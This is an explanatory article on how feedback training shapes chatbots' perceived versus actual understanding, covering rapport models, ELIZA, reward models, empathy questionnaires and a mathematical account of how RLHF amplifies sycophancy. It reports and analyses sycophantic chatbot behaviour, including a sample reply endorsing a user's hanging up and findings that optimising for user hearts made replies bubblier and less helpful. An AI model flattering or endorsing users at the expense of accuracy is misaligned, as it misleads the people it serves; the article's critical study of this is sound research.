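# Measuring perceived understanding and rapport in responses from feedback-trained chatbots

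## Feeling understood, being understood, and training on human feedback

People who talk to chatbots about their lives often report that the program "gets" them. This is called *perceived understanding*, a person's own judgement that the other party grasped what they meant, felt or needed. *Actual understanding* is how well a reply matches what the person meant, felt or needed, and measuring it requires evidence other than the person's impression of the reply. The difference matters because developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which record impressions. Such training can make people feel understood more often, but we need separate evidence to tell whether the replies also come closer to what people mean.

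### One message, four replies

Suppose a woman types this to a chatbot: "My sister and I fought about Mum's birthday. She said I never help, so I hung up on her. Now I keep looking at my phone." Before the chatbot answers, she writes on a slip of paper that she is ashamed of hanging up and wants to ring her sister back but does not know how to begin.

| Reply | Does she feel understood? | Does it match the slip? |
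|---|---|---|
| "It sounds as if hanging up bothers you more than what she said. Shall we work out how to start the call?" | Yes | Yes |
| "That sounds so painful. You do so much for your family and nobody sees it. You were right to hang up. Take all the distance you need." | Yes | No |
| "Text her: sorry I hung up, can I ring tomorrow?" | No | Yes |
| "Here are five ideas for a parent's birthday on a budget." | No | No |

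The comforting reply is written for someone who is angry and wants distance, but she is ashamed and wants her sister back. It can still leave her feeling understood, because it is kind, takes her side, and may half convince her that she was angry all along. The slip has to come first because of that last effect. The suggested text message is just what she needed, but it sounds brusque, and she comes away thinking that the program missed how bad she felt.

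The comforting reply also combines things that studies need to distinguish. "That sounds so painful" shows *warmth*, meaning friendly, caring wording. Adding that anyone would be hurt by such an accusation would be *validation*, which is telling a person that their feelings make sense. "You were right to hang up" is *endorsement*, which is telling a person that their belief or conduct is right. A reply can do some of these without the others. For example, "I can see how much this hurts, and I think you owe her an apology" is warm and validating but withholds endorsement. A flat "she was wrong" endorses the user's view without any warmth. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The comforting reply may well be sycophantic, because the program has only one side's account of one phone call.

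Actual understanding is harder to measure than the slip of paper suggests. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that no absolutely reliable test of it exists, because certainty would require sharing the other person's entire life experience. People get by with understanding that is good enough for some purpose, and researchers similarly pick a narrow target. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, for instance, measures the gap between a person's guess at a partner's attitude on a topic and the attitude the partner reported. That works well for one opinion on one subject, but a feeling such as shame over a phone call is harder to reduce to a number.

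Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017) reviewed the research in *Toward understanding understanding* and concluded that people's perceptions of being understood are only modestly related to being understood. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* cites earlier work finding that how well partners think they know each other often fails to predict how well they do. Perceived understanding also correlates with relationship satisfaction more strongly than actual understanding does, according to the research summarised in *Adolescents’ Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*. These are correlations, so a happy relationship may make people feel understood as much as feeling understood makes them happy with the relationship. A chatbot that made users feel understood without understanding them would be exploiting a gap that already exists between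 people.

### Two accounts from psychology

Most questionnaires in this area derive from one of two models of how people interact. One is Reis and Shaver's 1988 model of intimacy, which *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) describes step by step. One person discloses something personal, the other responds, and the speaker interprets the response. Closeness grows if the speaker takes the response as understanding (it accurately captures her needs, feelings and situation), validating (it confirms that the listener accepts and values her) and caring (it shows affection and concern). This combined impression is called *perceived partner responsiveness*. Reis and Shaver gave the speaker's interpretation more weight than the listener's actual response. The model does not require the listener to endorse what the speaker did, since a friend can accept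 her and care about her while thinking that she behaved badly.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries. In their first study, 69 undergraduates filled in a short record after every conversation of ten minutes or more for a week. A second study ran for two weeks and used broader measures. Perceived responsiveness accounted for part of the link between disclosure and intimacy, and in the second study disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. These results give decent support to the model as an account of how people experience closeness. But the participants rated both sides of each conversation, including their partners' disclosures, so the diaries cannot show whether any partner had understood them.

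Because the model depends so heavily on the speaker's interpretation, it applies to a program with little change. The "understanding" part can still be checked, as the slip of paper shows. Validation and care are harder to check. A program can print "your feelings matter", and the words can affect the reader, but acceptance and affection are attitudes, and a user questionnaire can't establish whether a chatbot has them. The process still seems to occur with chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues with 163 and 158 participants in Italy, who each had one short conversation with a chatbot (identified only as running on "a popular language model"). In the second experiment, perceived responsiveness was the main link between what people disclosed and how connected they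 felt. The outcomes came from the participants' own ratings, so this finding, too, is about how they felt.

Feeling heard is closely related to perceived responsiveness. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) describes it as the sense of being understood, validated and valued. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) list somewhat different components: having a voice, receiving attention, empathy and respect, and sharing common ground with the other person. They treat feeling heard as arising from a particular conversation, whereas perceived responsiveness can describe a whole relationship. Many chatbot studies instead measure perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a reply seems to the person judging it, whatever produced the reply.

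All these measures mix feeling understood with feeling liked, which may lose information. *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds* argues that feeling understood has a separate function: people who feel misread may begin to doubt their picture of themselves or start to avoid the person who misread them. If so, feeling liked is a poor substitute for feeling understood. This is a concern about *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after rather than a related one. A scale labelled "understanding" has low construct validity if its scores mostly track warmth.

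The other model concerns *rapport*, a quality of an interaction that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divided into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. They showed that each can occur without the others. Boys trading insults attend to each other closely without being friendly. Old friends may be well coordinated even in a heated argument. Pedestrians at a busy crossing weave past one another while paying each other hardly any attention.

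Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that people judge rapport mostly by attentiveness and positivity in a first meeting, when they forgive some awkwardness, but later expect smooth coordination and give friendliness less weight. They derived this shift from theories of how relationships develop. It is a hypothesis, because the data in their article concern only positivity.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal held that rapport exists only in interaction between individuals, so it is unclear what it could be when one party is a program. "Mutual" attentiveness is doubtful, since a chatbot processes every word of a message without that amounting to interest. But they also allowed that a person can create rapport in someone else by showing attentive and positive cues without feeling anything. Those cues are the easiest for a chatbot to supply, by referring back to what the user wrote and wording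 its replies kindly. In Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's view, coordination is harder to fake because it depends on taking the other's perspective. Their examples of failure are mistimed turns and awkward pauses, most of which can't happen in a text chat where the program simply answers each message. Coordination there depends on whether each reply follows from what the person means. The woman who liked the comforting reply might notice a failure one message later, when she asks how to apologise and gets more encouragement to keep her distance. If the hypothesis about timing holds for programs too, a study of a single first chat will mostly measure friendliness.

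### ELIZA

People reacted this way to a program long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template tied to that keyword, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who catches only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wishing to seem sympathetic, asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule works whatever the words after "I am" mean. When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or reworked something from earlier in the conversation.

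The best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the setting because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts a later interview in which he said he was looking for a context where ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. This assumption preserves what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and the speaker then credits the partner with knowledge and insight that the replies did not contain.

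Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, a much later retelling, many users kept their sense of intimacy even after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. This evidence is anecdotal. Nobody surveyed the secretary about whether she felt understood, and wanting privacy is not quite the same thing. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and he noted that the replies quickly deteriorated when a user stopped playing along.

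People wrote ELIZA's rules by hand without using ratings, so feedback training cannot be the whole cause of feeling understood. Warmth and endorsement cannot be the whole cause either, since Weizenbaum's published sample conversation contains only one sympathetic line ("I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED") and no praise. Most of the replies are bare questions. Weizenbaum pointed out in 1967 that nearly every reply responds only to the line just before it, and that any continuity a reader perceives is illusory.

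### How feedback training works

*Feedback training* means adjusting a model so that it produces more of what people, or models used in their place, rate highly. It starts with a language model that has already learned to continue a passage plausibly by training on a very large body of text. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, which Meta used from 2024 on to turn its Llama 3.1 model into characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

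Raters first see a conversation and two possible next replies, and choose the more engaging one. Their recorded choices are the *preference data*. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a score, and training adjusts it to score the chosen replies higher than the rejected ones. In the last stage, the chatbot generates replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The cycle then repeats with new conversations. Nie and colleagues keep each step small, because a chatbot trained too hard to raise its scores ends up fitting the reward model's mistakes. They also discard pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not simply learn to favour replies that are long or full of emojis.

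Suppose a rater, without the slip of paper, compares the comforting reply and the suggested text message as responses to the message about the sister. The comforting reply may well win. If it does, the preference data record only that it won, not why, and training on them pushes the reward model towards scoring such replies highly. Where a misunderstanding is obvious, as with the birthday ideas, the same procedure pushes the chatbot towards actual understanding. The effect of the training therefore depends a good deal on which mistakes a rater can see.

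It also depends on who the rater is. Some of Meta's annotators read finished conversations and judged the last reply, giving a *third-party rating*, which comes from someone who took no part in the conversation. Others chatted with the character themselves and judged each answer as it came, giving a *recipient rating*, which comes from the person the reply was addressed to. But a paid annotator is probably not dealing with a real, recent upset, such as having just hung up on a sister.

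Clicks from the public are a more natural form of recipient rating. Nie and colleagues tried predicting several user signals, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user carried on within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy and used only the predictions of thumbs-up and of carrying on to help select training examples. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, went further with Llama 3 70B in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, which happens to about one message in a thousand, and used it alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, users left 28% more of them than with the baseline model, but the tone grew more "positive and bubbly" and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model was also poor at telling factual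 answers from non-factual ones, so hearts apparently reflect a reply's tone far better than its accuracy.

Another variant replaces people with simulated users during training. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user talks with the chatbot and has an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after each reply. The final score is the reward. *EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and how willing to engage, and adds a reward for each reply that improves the user's state, so that training can credit the specific replies that helped. Simulation makes long conversations cheap to run. But the reward depends on the simulated user's mood, so the chatbot would score well for the wrong reply if, for example, a simulated sister calmed down after being told "you were right to hang up".

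## Questionnaires for perceived understanding and rapport

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply. To find out whether they felt understood, researchers usually ask them to rate how much they agree with each of a list of statements, called items. Many of these questionnaires come from research on conversations between people. Even scales with almost the same name can have quite different items.

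| Scale | Items | Answers | What an item looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling Heard Scale | 8 | 1 to 5 | "We understood each other" |
| Perceived partner responsiveness | 18 | 1 to 9 | "The other person is responsive to my needs" |
| Responsiveness, short chatbot version | 6 | 1 to 7 | How far the chatbot made the person feel "affirmed" |
| PETS, emotional responsiveness | 6 | Slider, 0 to 100 | "The system expressed emotions" |
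| PETS, understanding and trust | 4 | Slider, 0 to 100 | "The system understood my goals" |
| Working Alliance Inventory, short revised version | 12 | 1 to 5 | Whether client and therapist agree on what to work on |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire | 18 | Pairs of opposites | "Warm – Cold" |

### How the main scales came about

Roos and colleagues began their Feeling Heard Scale with 16 items. One was general ("In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)") and the rest covered voice, attention, empathy, respect and common ground. In a Dutch survey, 194 people recalled an online conversation in which they had or had not felt heard and rated it on all 16 items. The researchers then used *factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. The five groups they expected, one for each component, overlapped so heavily (with correlations between .69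 and .99) that they concluded people experience feeling heard as a single thing. They cut near-duplicates and items that fitted poorly, which left eight. The single-factor structure held up in a second survey of 1,000 people in the United States.

One item cut from the feeling-heard scale, "we looked at things differently", correlated only weakly with the others. Its negative wording may be part of the reason, but the result also fits the idea that a person can feel heard by someone who disagrees with them. For chatbots, a scale that counted agreement as part of feeling heard would favor sycophantic replies. Agreement still matters to some people, though. When Roos and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words why they had felt heard or unheard, some mentioned it, including one whose supervisor "stood firm".

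The full scale for perceived partner responsiveness has 18 items. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a much shorter version, in which participants rated how far a chatbot made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Averaging these six ratings mixes understanding with approval, so someone who felt thoroughly affirmed but barely understood could get the same score as someone who felt thoroughly understood but barely affirmed. The problem is worst in studies of sycophancy like this one, because a chatbot that takes the user's side will raise the "affirmed" rating almost by definition.

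In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had been rewording human empathy scales for machines, mostly without checking whether they still worked. They interviewed experts to produce 100 new items, had other experts narrow these down, and tested the remaining items on 324 people who listened to recordings of people using various systems. They then used four videos to validate the scale with another 396 people. The final ten items fall into two groups, emotional responsiveness and "understanding and trust". The second group has three items about whether the system understands the user's goals, needs and intentions, and one about trust.

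None of those three understanding items mentions feelings. The woman who hung up on her sister could agree that the suggested text message showed an understanding of her goals and still think the program had missed how bad she felt. On PETS, that complaint would fall under emotional responsiveness, which includes items such as "The system considered my mental state".

The Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from psychotherapy, covers whether client and therapist agree on the goals of treatment and how to pursue them, and whether they share a bond of liking, trust and respect. Researchers adapt it by replacing the therapist with the chatbot. This works reasonably well for goals and methods, since a user can tell whether a chatbot keeps steering her towards something she doesn't want. The bond items are odder because she also has to judge whether the chatbot likes her. An especially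 relevant bond item covers whether the therapist cares about the client even when the client does things the therapist disapproves of. A user can't judge this about a chatbot that endorses everything, because she never sees how it treats her when it disapproves.

Rapport scales for virtual agents tend to include items about closeness, such as "I felt a strong connection with the chatbot". *A Robot That Listens* (2025) combined PETS with two closeness measures and a set of questions about the conversation. Some of those questions roughly match Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's three parts of rapport: participants rated how much the robot seemed to pay attention, how much they enjoyed talking to it, and how often it said something that did not make sense. The last is only a rough measure of coordination, the third part, because a reply can make sense and still not follow from what the person meant.

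### Similar names, different qualities

A user can easily agree with some of these statements but not others: "The chatbot understood my goals", "I felt a strong connection with the chatbot" and "The chatbot expressed emotions". A man who gets quick, correct help with a tax form may agree with the first and find the other two absurd. Someone who talks to a companion character every night may agree with the last two even though the character often confuses her children's names.

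*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that affected the two halves of PETS differently. In it, 234 people described personal problems to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw a short "thinking" note about the chatbot's intention to be caring, others saw one about relying on expert knowledge, and others saw none. The emotional responsiveness score was 49 out of 100 with the caring note and 35 with no note. The score for understanding and trust was 72 with the expert note and 62 with no note. The total scores for the two notes were close, at 56 and 52, so the totals alone would not have shown this pattern.

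The same prompt generated the advice in all three groups, so there is little reason to think the chatbot with the expert note understood people's problems any better. Some of the rise in its score may come from the trust item. But the result shows that a program can raise its score for "understanding" by describing itself as competent.

Labels can mislead in other ways. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) includes a measure of "state empathy towards AI", which records how much empathy the user feels for the chatbot, not how much the user perceives from it. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents judged written examples of chatbot conversations. The humanness score averages ratings on five pairs of opposites, including "not aware" to "aware" and "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", so a chatbot could score as more human just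 by writing clearer sentences.

Questionnaires can also mix warmth with human-likeness. In *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023), a scale for how people picture a machine they talk to, "Warm – Cold" belongs to the same factor as "Human-like – Machine-like". Competence and dependability form a separate factor. Scoring these factors separately, rather than adding them up, better shows whether a friendly tone changed the impression of understanding.

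### What an alpha of .96 shows

*Reliability* is how consistently a questionnaire measures something. Researchers most often report it as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree strongly with one item also agree strongly with the rest. For items with a similar spread of answers, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Adding items or making them more alike raises alpha.

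In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) measured feeling heard with three items: "I feel heard", "I feel listened to" and "I feel understood". They report an alpha of .96 and describe the items as a validated scale by Roos and colleagues. But the scale Roos and colleagues validated has eight items, though they suggested that its one general item might serve as a short substitute because it accounted for about half the variation in the full scale. The three-item set is a different instrument and needs its own evidence of validity.

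By the formula, an alpha of .96 for three items implies an average correlation of about .89 between them. Roos and colleagues had treated correlations of .80 or more as a sign that two items might be redundant, and usually dropped one of the pair. So the alpha is high partly because the three statements are nearly paraphrases of one another. That isn't necessarily a fault in a short scale, but it makes the alpha weak evidence about what the scale measures.

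If participants had also rated "I liked this reply", and their answers had correlated with the other three items at the same .89, alpha would have risen slightly, to .97, even though the new item measures liking. Alpha therefore can't be used to distinguish a scale of feeling heard from a scale of general approval when people answer every item in much the same way.

Testing a scale's *validity* requires comparing it with something outside the scale. One direct check is to have the same people also rate their satisfaction, then test whether a model with separate factors for feeling heard and satisfaction fits their answers clearly better than a model with one factor. Roos and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Feeling Heard Scale and a 20-item measure of intimacy, because scores on the two correlated at .84. Two factors fitted much better than one, although the factors correlated at .89.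 The overlap came largely from intimacy items such as "the other person was willing to listen to me", which could equally have been in the Feeling Heard Scale.

Roos and colleagues also found that feeling heard correlated at .63 with liking the other person, which leaves a fair amount of room for the two to differ. Its correlation with having got what one wanted from the conversation was higher (.75), higher even than its correlation with perceived responsiveness (.66). They argue that people can feel heard without getting their way. Even so, a chatbot that simply gives people what they ask for might score high on feeling heard partly because they are satisfied with the outcome.

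Another check is whether a score predicts something that liking alone does not. In the American survey, people who had felt less heard were more inclined to avoid another conversation with the same person, and feeling heard predicted this better than liking, trust or any other measure. This is good evidence that the eight items capture something distinct in conversations between people, though people only reported an intention to avoid the other person, and did so in the same questionnaire. Their actual choices would be stronger evidence, because choices don't always follow ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports one such difference.

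The main text of *Empathy on Demand* reports no factor analysis testing whether feeling heard is distinct from liking or helpfulness. Bergner and colleagues collected helpfulness ratings from the same people and published their data, so somebody could run one. It would bear on their explanation as well as their measure. They argue that replies made people more confident of coping by making them feel heard. If the scores for feeling heard and confidence both mostly reflected how much people liked a reply, the same statistical link would appear even if feeling heard had no effect on confidence.

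Researchers who compare chatbots with people also need to test for *measurement invariance*, which means that a scale works the same way in two groups or settings. They check in three steps whether the items form the same factors in both, whether each item is tied to its factor about equally strongly, and whether people with the same underlying impression give about the same answer to each item. Suppose two people feel equally understood, one by a friend and the other by a chatbot, but the second hesitates to agree that a program "tried to put itself in my shoes". The chatbot then gets a lower score for a reason unrelated to how understood the person felt.

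Roos and colleagues validated their scale only on conversations between people, and participants in the PETS studies rated only technology, so neither could test for invariance between human and AI partners. Without that test, a difference between average human and chatbot scores is hard to interpret, especially if it is small. Researchers can still validate questionnaires about machines against other measures. For *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, 117 people also completed a usability scale for speech systems and a measure of their general tendency to attribute human traits to things. The questionnaire correlated with the parts of the usability scale that the researchers had predicted, but not with that general tendency.

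### Items that presuppose a mind

The Feeling Heard Scale includes the reversed item "the other was more concerned with him/herself than with what I said". This item makes sense for a human listener, but a chatbot would probably score very well on it only because it has no troubles of its own to bring up. Other items can give a chatbot an unfairly low score. "The system sympathized with me" can mean that the reply sounded sympathetic or that the system felt sympathy. Two users who thought equally well of a reply could answer at opposite ends of the slider because they hold different views about machines.

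This may explain part of an otherwise curious pattern in *Watching AI Think*. Even with the caring note, average emotional responsiveness stayed just below the midpoint of the scale, while understanding and trust was above 60 in every group. People seem readier to say that a chatbot understood their goals than that it sympathised. (The advice itself was also rather dry, which can't have helped.)

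Items about the user's own state avoid some of the difficulty. "The chatbot made me feel cared for" can be true even if the chatbot did not care about the user. But beliefs about the author can still affect the answers. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated medical advice as less empathetic and less reliable when its label named an AI as an author. Their ratings of how comprehensible it was did not change, perhaps because readers can judge clarity from the text alone.

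### Halo and demand effects

A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression influences the answers to specific questions. A user who finds a chatbot pleasant may also rate it as intelligent, trustworthy and understanding without considering each quality separately. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 18 people talked to a robot about past pain. A version that acknowledged their feelings was rated higher than a neutral version for empathy, emotional intelligence, trust, working alliance and perceived understanding. Participants may have found it better in each of these five ways, but it is equally possible that they liked it more overall and therefore rated it higher on everything. A study of that size can't settle which explanation is right.

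The unchanged comprehensibility ratings for the medical advice suggest a way to check for a halo effect. If a change of tone raises scores for both "understood my situation" and qualities it could not have affected, such as factual accuracy, a halo effect is the likely cause. If only some scores change, participants are distinguishing at least some of the qualities. For example, Cox and colleagues found no reliable difference in competence or respect between their three groups, so a halo effect cannot fully explain their results.

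*Demand effects* arise when participants work out what a study is about and answer accordingly, often without meaning to. The caring note in *Watching AI Think* described an intention to validate the user's feelings. Minutes later, participants had to judge whether the chatbot had "considered my mental state", and some may have been repeating what they had just read. The Dutch survey on feeling heard has a milder version of this problem. Every item distinguished conversations in which people had felt heard from those in which they had not, but the researchers had just asked participants to recall one kind or the other.

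### Languages and cultures

The best evidence on translation is for PETS. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 in an English-language sample, most of whom lived in Europe. Each participant watched one of four videos, two showing an empathic companion and two showing a plain app. The English and Chinese versions passed the three steps of the invariance test reasonably well, and both were highly reliable, with alphas of .96 and .94.

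The obvious Chinese word for "sympathized" often implies pity, so the translators used one closer to shared feeling. The trust item was more strongly associated with the understanding items in Chinese than in English.

The two samples rated the empathic companions about equally, but the Chinese participants rated the plain apps far higher, with a gap between medians of up to 52 points for emotional responsiveness. Subtracting the plain apps' scores from the empathic companions' scores would therefore show a much smaller benefit from empathic design in the Chinese sample.

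The preprint offers three possible reasons. Chinese respondents may use the very bottom of a scale less often, the two recruitment companies may supply different kinds of participants, or the absence of empathy may mean different things in different cultures. Passing the invariance test does not rule out the first, because a response habit that affects all items equally looks the same as a real difference in opinion.

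The two subscales of PETS also overlapped more in Chinese than in English, with correlations of .94 and .85 respectively. A one-factor model fitted the Chinese answers almost as well as a two-factor model. For those participants, emotional responsiveness and understanding were close to one overall impression, so conclusions that depend on separating them need particular care outside English.

### Who rates, and how much they read

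The person who wrote the message has a great advantage as a rater because she knows what she meant, and only she can report whether she felt understood. But the reply may change her account of herself, which is why she had to fill in the slip of paper before she read the reply.

A third party has no such stake in the exchange and can compare dozens of replies in an afternoon. But he has to guess what the writer needed, and he may well assume it is what he would have wanted himself. Trained experts have to make the same guess. The Therapist Empathy Scale, for instance, has nine items for outside raters who analyse a therapist's speech. A clinician would probably notice that "take all the distance you need" is risky advice when based on one side of one story, but she wouldn't know about the shame unless the message revealed it. Schmidmaier and colleagues wrote PETS from the user's point of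 view partly because earlier research suggested that observers judge empathy less effectively.

Recipient and third-party ratings support different conclusions even where they agree. *AI can help people feel heard* relied on recipients' ratings and used third-party raters in a follow-up, so its main results are about how replies affected the people they were written for. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* measured how compassionate the replies seemed to people other than the recipient.

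Many studies use raters who weren't the real recipients of the replies they judged. Bergner and colleagues had participants imagine that a stranger had insulted them online and that they had then received a certain reply. The adolescents in *I am here for you* judged conversations on paper. PETS has items about "me" and "my needs", but it is based on ratings by people who watched or listened to somebody else using a system. People who only imagine receiving a reply can't report whether it matched a need they never had. Bergner and colleagues found much the same pattern among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves, which slightly eases this concern, although those people were also rating replies to an invented incident.

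What a questionnaire can measure also depends on how much of a conversation raters read. Single replies are easy to compare fairly because every rater starts from the same message. But several items in the Feeling Heard Scale, such as "I could say what I really wanted to say" and "we understood each other", make little sense for a single reply. A single reply also gives raters almost no evidence of coordination between the two parties.

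Ratings of a whole conversation can capture a failure that surfaces later, or a misunderstanding that the chatbot repairs when the user objects. But a single rating at the end doesn't show which replies influenced it, and a warm goodbye may affect it more than an early mistake. Collecting ratings of individual replies as well would show whether people feel understood in conversations made up of replies they like.

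## Theory and preference data on what raters reward

Feedback training relies mostly on raters' choices between two replies, not on questionnaires like these. The choices don't record why a rater preferred a reply, so it isn't obvious that training on them makes a chatbot sound more understanding. That depends on whether raters prefer replies that sound understanding, which must be measured, and on how strongly training magnifies a small preference, which can be worked out mathematically.

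### How training magnifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a preference from raters' choices to a chatbot's behaviour. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for feedback training with a reward model.) They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives every reply a score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

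P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two replies have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. A reply that scores 0.5 higher wins 62% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

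The base model is the chatbot before this stage. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different replies have moved from the base model's. The penalty limits how far the chatbot can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The number β sets the strength of training, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model.

This problem has an exact solution. For each message,

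new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(βr) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's replies, and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training adds no new replies. It only makes the replies that the base model could already have given more or less likely, depending on their reward.

Shapira and colleagues derive from this a result for any trait of a reply that someone can score within fixed limits:

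change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, exp(βr)) / Z

Here Cov is the covariance across the base model's replies, which is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to have a higher exp(βr). Because Z is always positive, training raises the trait exactly when this covariance is positive. If training is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so it is enough to check whether replies with more of the trait tend to get more reward.

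Shapira and colleagues apply the result to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Extending the result to replies that sound understanding requires no change to the algebra, but their evidence about sycophancy does not support that extension.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answering messages like the one about the sister confidently reflects a feeling in 40% of its replies ("You're hurt because nobody sees what you do") and asks what she meant in the other 60% ("Is it what she said that bothers you, or hanging up?"). Suppose also that every reflective reply scores 0.5 higher than every question, so raters prefer the reflective reply 62% of the time.

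Only differences between scores matter, so the questions can have a score of 0. At β = 1, the solution multiplies the weight of the reflective replies by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. This raises their weight from 0.40 to 0.66, while the questions' weight stays at 0.60, so reflective replies make up 0.66 / 1.26, or 52%, of all replies. At β = 4, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, and reflective replies make up 83% of all replies, even though raters choose them over questions only 62% of the time.

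Training in small steps does not prevent this. Four rounds at β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, multiply the weights by the same factor as one round at β = 4 if the reward gap stays the same. This matters for systems like Meta's social characters, where Nie and colleagues kept each step small but repeated the cycle with new conversations.

The predicted increase also depends on how often the base model already gives reflective replies. If 2% of its replies were reflective, β = 4 would raise their share to only 13%. The increase is largest when the base model often gives both kinds of reply.

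In practice, replies of the same kind get different rewards, and dropping the simplifying assumption that they don't can reverse the result. Suppose that nine in ten reflective replies score 0.5 lower than a question, and the tenth, which raters find unusually perceptive, scores 1 higher. Reflective replies now score lower on average, and at β = 1 their share falls from 40% to 35%. At β = 4, however, their share rises from 40% to 79%, and nearly all of these are the perceptive kind. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few replies with very high rewards can reverse the effect in this way, so the average reward predicts the outcome reliably only when training is weak.

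Reflective replies can also differ in accuracy. Suppose half of them name what the woman feels and half name something else. If raters can't tell which are right, both halves score 0.5. If they can, suppose the wrong ones score 0, no better than a question.

| Reply | Base model | After training at β = 4, raters miss wrong guesses | After training at β = 4, raters catch wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
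| Reflects the right feeling | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Reflects the wrong feeling | 20% | 42% | 9% |
| Asks what she meant | 60% | 17% | 26% |

When raters don't notice wrong guesses, correct readings become more common, but confident misreadings increase just as fast, because the chatbot guesses more often without guessing any better. It also asks far fewer of the questions that would have revealed a mistake. The same procedure makes most replies correct when raters do catch the wrong guesses. The mathematics therefore doesn't imply that feedback training favours apparent understanding over actual understanding.

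### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the reward favours agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from existing test sets and added either a mistaken suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 128 replies, half under instructions to endorse the mistake and half under instructions to correct it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies did on the rest.

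They also checked whether this gap predicts behaviour by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. This substitute for training takes less compute, and considering more replies has much the same effect as raising β. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in the predicted direction, at least for factual mistakes. The evidence doesn't cover feelings, and replies written on instruction may differ from those a chatbot would give on its own. Experiments that train models to be warmer test the extension to feelings more directly.

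Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may pick the reply that seems more supportive, or that spares the user embarrassment, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. Shared mistakes should be most common when users rate replies to their own messages, so the researchers conjecture that users' ratings produce more sycophantic chatbots than outsiders' ratings do.

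If this conjecture is right, recipient ratings involve a trade-off. The woman who hung up on her sister is best placed to notice that a reply misses her shame, but she may also be the most pleased to read that she was right to hang up.

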